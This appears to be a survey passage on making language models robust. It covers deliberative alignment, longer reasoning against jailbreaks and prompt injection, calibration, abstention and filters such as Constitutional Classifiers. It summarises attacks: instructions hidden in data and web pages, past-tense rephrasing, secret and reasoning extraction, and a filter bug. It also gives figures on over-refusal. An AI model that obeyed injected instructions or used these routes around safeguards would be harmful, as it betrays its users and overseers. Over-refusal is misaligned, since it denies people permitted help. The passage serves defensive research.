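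The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores the model's own responses against the written rules. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with an AI in place of the human raters.

When OpenAI published the method, The Decoder reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing harmful requests and allowing acceptable ones. The comparison couldn't isolate the method's effect, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways. OpenAI also reported that the training carried over to languages and encodings that it left out of the safety data. All four models are now obsolete, and *ROK-FORTRESS* found almost no translation gap in newer models from the same three companies.

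Pathmanathan and Huang ran a more controlled test, using reasoning from larger models to train small models that had no previous reasoning training. An adaptive attacker, another model that revised its prompts over several turns, succeeded 88% of the time against an ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 68% of the time after deliberative alignment. Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker's success rate fell from 68% to 18%.

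Larger teacher models produced safer training examples, but their students were not reliably safer. Small teachers harmed their students' general ability the most. A 14-billion-parameter model that learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost about half of its score on general tests.

### More reasoning for each request

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let it reason for longer on each request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks or giving the models any information about the attacks.

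Many of the tasks had one clearly correct response. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.

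Longer reasoning helped a lot on these tasks. One attack on the mathematics problems filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack more effective, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The hidden web instructions also stopped working in most settings.

Longer reasoning did not always help, even on clear tasks. With very little reasoning, the model sometimes failed to carry out the attacker's more complicated instructions, so a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. An attacker who could change the model's embeddings without limit succeeded almost every time. When the researchers limited the size of those changes, longer reasoning helped, but an attacker who controlled enough embeddings still often succeeded.

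Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They looked for prompts that made the model break its content rules, then tried the successful prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
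| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the effort testers needed but did not stop them. Each percentage is based on 80 prompts, so the differences between the top three levels are too small to be meaningful.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and fail more often, although o1-preview mostly resisted it. Developers could monitor for suspiciously short reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

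### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

Longer reasoning gave mixed results on harmful requests. Against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 requests, robustness rose almost steadily as the models reasoned for longer. But an attacker model that could rephrase the requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Putting the requests in the past tense raised the success rate of one attack from under 5% to as much as 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly help.

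The difference is that the mathematics task has a complete rule, which is to ignore any text in the marked block. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that the rule applies. A rule against helping with wrongdoing may not settle whether a model should explain how people used to get away with plagiarism, since a teacher might ask the same question. Attackers exploit this by removing any sign of bad intent from their requests. A model that thinks carefully about the reworded request may correctly conclude that its rules allow an answer.

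Zaremba and colleagues claim only that longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules to unfamiliar cases. They compare the model to a judge and the rules to the law. More time can help a judge apply the law to an unusual case, but it can't fill a gap in the law. A safe response also depends on whether suitable rules exist, whether the model knows them, and whether it can tell instructions apart from data.

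They blame the poor results on harmful requests mainly on a mismatch between the judge model that scored the replies and the rules o1 had learned. Their examples support this, since the judge marked a fairly general answer about plagiarism as harmful. Still, an attacker may be able to use information from answers the rules allow, and longer reasoning does not solve that problem, whether or not the test counts those answers as failures.

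### When the attacker can see the reasoning

OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 models from users, so Zaremba and colleagues judged attacks by the final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) studied 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose reasoning anyone can read. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. A model that reached its limit had to answer at once, and one that tried to stop early was prompted to continue.

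Judged by their final answers, these models also did better with longer reasoning when their prompts explicitly told them to follow no other instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions inserted in its data with the largest reasoning budget, up from 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

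The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the unwanted text, even if the final answer was fine. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with the smallest reasoning budget to below 20% with the largest. Its robustness against leaking a secret fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

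A longer text has more places for something unsafe to appear. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being unsafe, regardless of the tokens before it, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In real reasoning, the risk varies from token to token, but the chance that the text contains something unsafe still can't fall as it gets longer.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, and dangerous instructions are just as useful there as in the answer. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model does, so an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm. The fall from 90% to below 20% is therefore the least worrying of these results.

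Hiding the reasoning removes most of the problem, but some models can call tools, such as a web search or an email program, while they are reasoning. In a simulation of this, one model avoided every unsafe call with a budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% of them with 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a Gray Swan contest, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

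### How much reasoning changes the decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied when reasoning models decide whether to refuse. For each of four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. The classifiers' balanced accuracy in predicting whether the model would eventually refuse was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The first token itself was almost useless for prediction.

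An early prediction is acceptable if the request is easy to judge, so the researchers also tested whether later reasoning could change the outcome. They cut off each chain of reasoning at various points and sampled eight final responses from each point. They then calculated $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of responses that were refusals. This value is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely, and 0 when all responses are refusals or all comply. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning.

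In the models' reasoning, a sentence in favour of refusing was sometimes followed by one in favour of answering, or vice versa. Between 71% and 92% of these apparent reversals had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts, but no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models answered more of both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

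This early decision may help explain why activation consistency training held up well against adaptive attacks in the study by Shah and colleagues. That method acts on the last few tokens before the reasoning begins, where Ri and colleagues found the signal growing sharply.

They also tested nine defences that try to make models reason more about safety. The table shows two of them. The first inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. The second, RAPO, trains the model to do more safety analysis for riskier requests. ASR is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered, and over-refusal is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refused. The harmful prompts came from unusually hard tests.

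| Model | ASR, no defence | Over-refusal, no defence | ASR, reminder | Over-refusal, reminder | ASR, RAPO | Over-refusal, RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 6.0 | 68.2 | 13.5 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 21.2 | 30.7 | 49.1 | 17.7 | 49.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 38.5 | 31.9 | 71.9 | 55.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 44.9 | 22.5 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 67.5 |

The reminder reduced harmful answers from every model but always increased over-refusal. RAPO did the same for the first two models and made the other two worse on both measures. The models had mostly become more likely to refuse, rather than better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

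These findings are compatible with the gains against prompt injection, because Ri and colleagues studied only harmful and harmless requests. Zaremba and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had also found that longer reasoning helped little with such requests. The largest model Ri and colleagues tested had 20 billion parameters, and much larger models may make better use of their reasoning.

### Unsafe replies inherited from the base model

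Pathmanathan and Huang also found that models with deliberative alignment had learned to respond safely but did not do so consistently. They sampled eight replies to each harmful request, and many of the requests that had produced an unsafe reply got a safe one more than half the time.

The researchers suspected the unsafe replies came from habits the model had before its safety training. To check, they compared the activations of the trained model with those of the original at the end of each reply. The two were more similar for unsafe replies than for safe ones. This correlation fits their explanation but can't prove it.

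They then used the similarity as a filter, generating eight replies and choosing the one whose activations were least like the original model's. On three jailbreak tests, this reduced the attack success rate by a relative average of 28%, 31% and 35%. The filter also lowered scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge, perhaps because replies that resemble the original model's are often good ones. The filter still helped after reinforcement learning, so that training had not removed the inconsistency.

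The filter barely helped models that had received only ordinary instruction tuning, so the inconsistency may be a side effect of teaching a model to reason. The filter also did little against the adaptive attacker. In the models trained with deliberative alignment, it lowered that attacker's success rate only from 68% to 66% on the Llama model and left it at 18% on the Qwen model.

### Recovering from an unsafe start

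In mathematics, a reasoning model can make a mistake, notice it and still reach the right answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found little sign of such self-correction in safety when they gave four open-weight models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning was rarely harmful, but when it was, the answer tended to be harmful too.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to recover. On harmful prompts, it earned one reward for considering harmful ideas in its reasoning and another for giving a safe answer. If $M$ is the highest harm score that a moderation tool gives a text, the rewards for reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ were

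$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(M(z),\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(y)$$

The cap of 0.3 removed any reward for more extreme reasoning. The idea was that exploring the harmful reading of an ambiguous request helps a model judge whether that reading is right. On harmless prompts, the model earned a reward for being helpful.

When the sum of the two rewards was applied to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts got worse. Training became stable when each reward applied only to its own part of the response.

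Kim and Kumar combined robustness to two attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score, with a maximum of 1. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same model trained only on answer safety and 0.909 for an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. They also replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text from another model. SEAR's answers to one set of requests then averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B.

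Most of SEAR's advantage over Qwen3-1.7B therefore came from safety training in general, and the extra reward added a few points. The same moderation tool provided the training rewards and scored this last test, so the result may overstate how well the method works. SEAR is also designed to produce more harmful reasoning than other models, so a developer would have to hide that reasoning from users.

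### Imagining attacks before answering

In *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no training. For each request, the model first describes how the request might lead it to give an inappropriate response, then how it could defend against those scenarios. It then receives the original request again and answers it with both analyses in context.

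The researchers expect that thinking about any plausible attack will make the model more cautious, even if it doesn't guess the actual one. The method might therefore help against attacks nobody has seen before.

In tests on four models, jailbreaks almost never succeeded. The models rejected no more than 4% of requests outright and answered 92% to 99% of adversarial questions correctly. These results are much better than those Ri and colleagues found for safety reminders, which raised over-refusal, but the two studies used different models and tests. A low rate of outright rejection also doesn't show that the answers were as useful as before. An attacker who knows about the extra steps could try to influence the scenarios the model generates.

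### Time and money

Longer reasoning makes every request slower and more expensive. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens and a speed of 100 tokens per second, 16,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 16 cents and take nearly three minutes, while 100 tokens would cost a tenth of a cent and take one second. Writing eight replies to choose from costs eight times as much as writing one, and imagining attacks adds two pieces of writing before each answer. Larger models also cost more to run, because the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

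A dedicated defence can take far less computation. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia spam classifiers using 0.001% of a model's pretraining computation, which reduced one attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. By their estimates, the same model would need about as much computation to write 560 replies with 16,000 tokens of reasoning each. A spam filter is much easier to defend than a chat model, but a popular chat service answers far more than 560 requests a day.

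Longer reasoning has the advantage that a developer can adjust it for each request. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning when the stakes are high. An assistant could answer a trivia question quickly and think for longer before sending an email or running a program, if it can recognise the risky step in advance.

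## Calibration and abstention

Adversarial training, longer reasoning and the other remedies described so far are meant to make a model respond correctly. Calibration is meant only to make the model's confidence match how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A calibrated model still makes mistakes, but a user can check the answers it is less confident in, or a program can pass them to a person. This would help most with unfamiliar inputs, where models make more mistakes, but only if the confidence stays accurate on those inputs.

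### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. For $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

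Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, warn that a low ECE can be misleading. If the model in the example gave every answer 65% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because 130 of the 200 answers are right. But the user would have no idea which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

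| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

With a confidence threshold of 80%, the original model would answer half the questions, and its accuracy would rise from 65% to 70%. The user would lose 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. Correcting the model's confidence from 90% to 70% would not improve this tradeoff, because the answers would still rank in the same order by confidence, but it would show that none meets the 80% threshold.

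### Why training makes models overconfident

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If the model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct them. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less so after reinforcement learning.

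Preference training has no such correction, so the probability of a favoured reply can rise above the rate at which such replies are correct.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer, and the developer divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

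If two options score 2 and 0, the model is 88% confident in the first at a temperature of 1 and 73% confident at a temperature of 2. The developer chooses the temperature that best fits a set of graded answers. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same.

A temperature that suits one subject may not suit another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama-3.1 model on multiple-choice questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.022 with a temperature fitted to similar questions. A temperature fitted in another domain raised the ECE from 0.178 without scaling to 0.251.

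Their alternative, CALM, changes the model itself. It is a bilevel method, which means that it solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{V}} H\big(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\alpha)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta;\alpha)$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains the weights $\theta$ to give correct answers. The outer problem adjusts $\alpha$, a set of temperatures and offsets for individual tokens, to make the model less certain on held-out questions $\mathcal{V}$. $H$ is entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it gives every option equal probability. Raising entropy alone could leave the model equally unsure about everything, so the inner problem keeps it accurate. The outer problem doesn't use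 correct answers, which should make it less likely to fit one subject too closely.

The table shows results for multiple-choice questions after training on general instructions.

| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy with CALM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
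| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8 | 51.6 |

CALM reduced the error for all four models, but Mistral-7B lost 8 points of accuracy, and Llama-3.1 lost an average of 5.8 points on five general tests. When the calibration data matched the test, ordinary temperature scaling worked better than CALM for every model. CALM is designed for overconfident models, so it could make an underconfident one worse.

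Ordinary fine-tuning can cause overconfidence too. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that ECE reached its lowest point early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method, early uncertainty anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving away from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

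$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current probabilities $p$ are from a target. The two targets are $p_{\text{early}}$, the early model's predictions, and $q$, which depends on how closely the early model's activations for a question resemble its typical activations for each answer option. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties.

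Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on three other sets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, anchoring reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.183 to 0.093 on harder science questions, from 0.067 to 0.025 on a second science test, and from 0.254 to 0.125 on commonsense questions. Accuracy on the harder science questions fell by about 2 points. With anchoring, confidence was still off by an average of 9 to 12 points on two of the three sets. The method also requires a fixed list of possible answers.

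### Stated confidence and repeated answers

People who use a commercial model often can't see its internal scores or change its weights, but they can ask it how confident it is. How well this works varies between models. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics and general questions. Stated confidence was less well calibrated than confidence based on token probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.268 compared with 0.197. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) found the opposite for GPT-4o-mini on three classification tasks, with an ECE of 0.119 for stated confidence and 0.206 for token probabilities.

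Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. With 100 answers per question, Zollo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.84, but generating that many answers is impractical for most users. Their method, BASC, needs only one answer per question when deployed.

To prepare BASC, a developer has the model answer each of several hundred questions at least twice. One pair of answers reveals little about a single question, but if the model would repeat its answer 80% of the time on a certain kind of question, about 80 of 100 such pairs will match. BASC groups answers by a signal such as the model's activations and estimates how often answers with that signal get repeated. This requires no correct answers to compare against. With two answers per training question, BASC achieved an ECE of 0.083, but its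 AUROC of 0.69 was well below the AUROC from answering each question 100 times.

The next table shows the ECE when the preparation questions differed from the test questions.

| Change between preparation and test | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | BASC | 100 repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the mathematics problems | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| One mathematics test to another | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
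| One question-answering test to another | 0.290 | 0.398 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

BASC transferred well between languages but hardly helped when transferred between mathematics tests. In the mathematics transfer, a simpler version that used token probabilities as its signal had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.140, which was worse than that of the uncorrected probabilities.

Agreement fails as a guide when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If $C$ is the reported confidence, $S$ the chance that the model would repeat its answer, and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

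$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\big|$$

The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement. Zollo and colleagues prove that this error shrinks, on average, as the number of preparation questions grows, if new questions come from the same source. The second term is the gap between agreement and correctness, which more ungraded questions can't reduce.

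Jawad and Caragea's method, CaliDist, tests whether a model keeps its answer when asked the same question with misleading additions, such as a suggestion that a different answer might be right. Let $\mu$ be the share of these altered prompts on which the model changes its answer, weighted by its confidence in the new one, and $\delta$ the change in its average confidence. The reliability score is $(1-\mu)/(\delta+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. CaliDist multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on this score, so it can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

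CaliDist lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.23 to 0.07 across six models and seven classification tasks. Part of the gain comes from fitting its factor on 200 graded examples per task. On Llama-3.1-8B, temperature scaling alone cut ECE from 0.152 to 0.074, and CaliDist reached about 0.044. But distraction did add information on Qwen3-8B, where it improved AUROC on all four tasks reported.

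CaliDist worked less well with stated confidence. On GPT-4o-mini, the ECE was 0.119 before CaliDist was applied and between 0.109 and 0.122 afterward, depending on the kind of distraction. Under distribution shift, factors fitted on two easier tasks still improved calibration on two harder ones. All the open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to distract.

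### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. In Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, a reasoning model gives one estimate before it starts reasoning and another after it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $c$ is 1 or 0 for the current attempt, the reward, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, is

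$$r = c + \big[1-(p_{\text{before}}-\hat p)^2\big] + \big[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\big]$$

The first estimate should match the model's general success rate on the problem, and the second should match the result of this attempt. Squared error encourages honest estimates because, if an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the average penalty for stating $p$ is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p=q$. The separate reward for a correct answer is necessary because a model could otherwise score well on calibration by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

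Finlay and colleagues trained two models only on mathematics problems, then tested them on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table compares CALIBER with training that rewarded only correct answers. The accuracy and AUROC figures are for the CALIBER models.

| Test and model size | Accuracy, % | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
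|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7B | 38 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, 30B | 58 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 63 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 57 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 5 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.67 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 5 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.67 |

These are large improvements on subjects that the calibration training did not cover. Swapping the targets of the two estimates raised the ECE on all three tests for both models, so matching each estimate to the right target seems to matter.

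The smaller model's GPQA result is less useful than its low ECE suggests, because an AUROC of 0.59 means that its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Calibration clearly failed on SimpleQA, where the larger model answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, but its ECE of 0.399 means that its average confidence was at least 35%. Users most need accurate warnings on a test like this, where nearly every answer is wrong.

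### Why statistical guarantees lapse

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers rather than a single one, with a formal guarantee that the set includes the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a developer has 99 graded questions and scores each by how unlikely the model found the correct answer. The 90th-lowest score becomes the cut-off, and the set for a new question includes every answer that scores no higher. If the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set has a 90% chance of including that answer.

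The argument fails if new questions are systematically harder, because their correct answers will more often have high scores. It can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's behaviour changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that coverage averaged 90.2% across eight small models when they ran with the same settings as in calibration, but the guarantee did not hold under other settings. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw other AI agents all give the same wrong answer.

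*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble those in the new domain. This improved coverage on MMLU under shift. Like other reweighting methods, it can't help much with kinds of questions that are missing from the calibration data.

### Why models guess

Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty, unlike a safety refusal, which is made because an answer could do harm. A model with good confidence estimates could abstain whenever its confidence was too low, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when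 it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p>t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right then expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right expects to lose 0.2.

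This works only if the model is calibrated. In the earlier example, the model would answer the 100 questions on which it was 90% confident. With 70 right and 30 wrong, it would score −20, so it would have done better to abstain on all of them.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the offer of abstention but barely used the threshold, even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

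Larger models respond more to the threshold, though not reliably. Moon reports that in a later test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar experiment with four-option questions. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of these questions at a threshold of 10%, although even a random guess would have a 25% chance of being right.

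A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. This guarantees that raising the threshold never increases the number of questions answered, but the method still depends on calibration. Moon fitted the confidence estimates on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, this method scored worse than simply offering the models the option to abstain.

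### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets that included questions models should not answer, such as those with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated facts. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. These models are now old, so the result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning training than about current products.

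*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models may recognize when a question is unsolvable, but the models still did not abstain.

Newer work has made abstention easier to measure. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist, so no model can have learned the right answer. Its results suggest that models' behaviour on these questions predicts their behaviour on rare but real concepts well. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format, which a program can count without a judge model. The untrained model still needed the original scoring method, so part of any difference between the two models could come from the scoring.

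### When the input is adversarial

Calibration is averaged over many answers, so a well-calibrated model can still have very high robust risk. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 10 of every 100 answers it gives at 90% confidence, and an attacker who finds those questions can ask only them.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks could seriously distort a model's stated confidence as well as change its answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* tested a safeguard that acts on confident answers and passes uncertain ones to a person. With Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the safeguard accepted the attacker's answer in 71% of the cases where other agents had changed the model's answer.

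Jailbreaks are a different problem because they are failures of conduct, not knowledge. A model that gives dangerous instructions may be correct and well calibrated in its confidence that they would work, so a confidence threshold would let the reply through. Similarly, a model that follows a hidden instruction to send an email may have high confidence that it sent the email correctly, but that confidence doesn't measure whether it should have sent the email at all.

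*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention and safety refusal are distinct but not independent inside models, and that suppressing abstention can also weaken refusals. A developer who makes a model less likely to abstain on ordinary questions should therefore test its refusals again.

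## Filters and monitors around the model

No training set can cover every input a chat model will receive, so developers also put separate programs around the model. Filters block harmful requests or replies, and monitors flag them, for example so that a person can review them. Most filters and monitors rely on a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful.

An attacker then has to get past the whole system. With a filter on the input and another on the output, the chance that a harmful reply reaches the user is

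$$P(\text{harm}) = P(M)\;P(I \mid M)\;P(O \mid M, I)$$

where $M$ means that the model gives the harmful reply, $I$ that the input filter misses the request, and $O$ that the output filter misses the reply. If each part failed independently on 10% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. But a disguise that fools one part often fools another, so the real figure is usually higher.

A developer can retrain a filter in response to a new attack without changing the model's other abilities. But the software connecting the filter to the model can also fail. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after a filter had flagged a reply, and for a while a tester seemed to have beaten the filter itself.

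### Constitutional Classifiers

That test comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which studies filters against universal jailbreaks, meaning jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a given area. The team had tried fine-tuning the model on successful attacks, but the protection did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

The method starts with a constitution, a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, block help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Specifying what to allow helps limit over-refusal.

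A language model without safety training then writes requests that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The team adds translations and paraphrases of these texts, and versions that use known jailbreak techniques. It also has a model invent further attacks, and adds ordinary harmless requests.

Two fine-tuned language models learn from this data. The input classifier checks the request before the model answers. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Users can therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for a check on the finished text. The output classifier's training loss is

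$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

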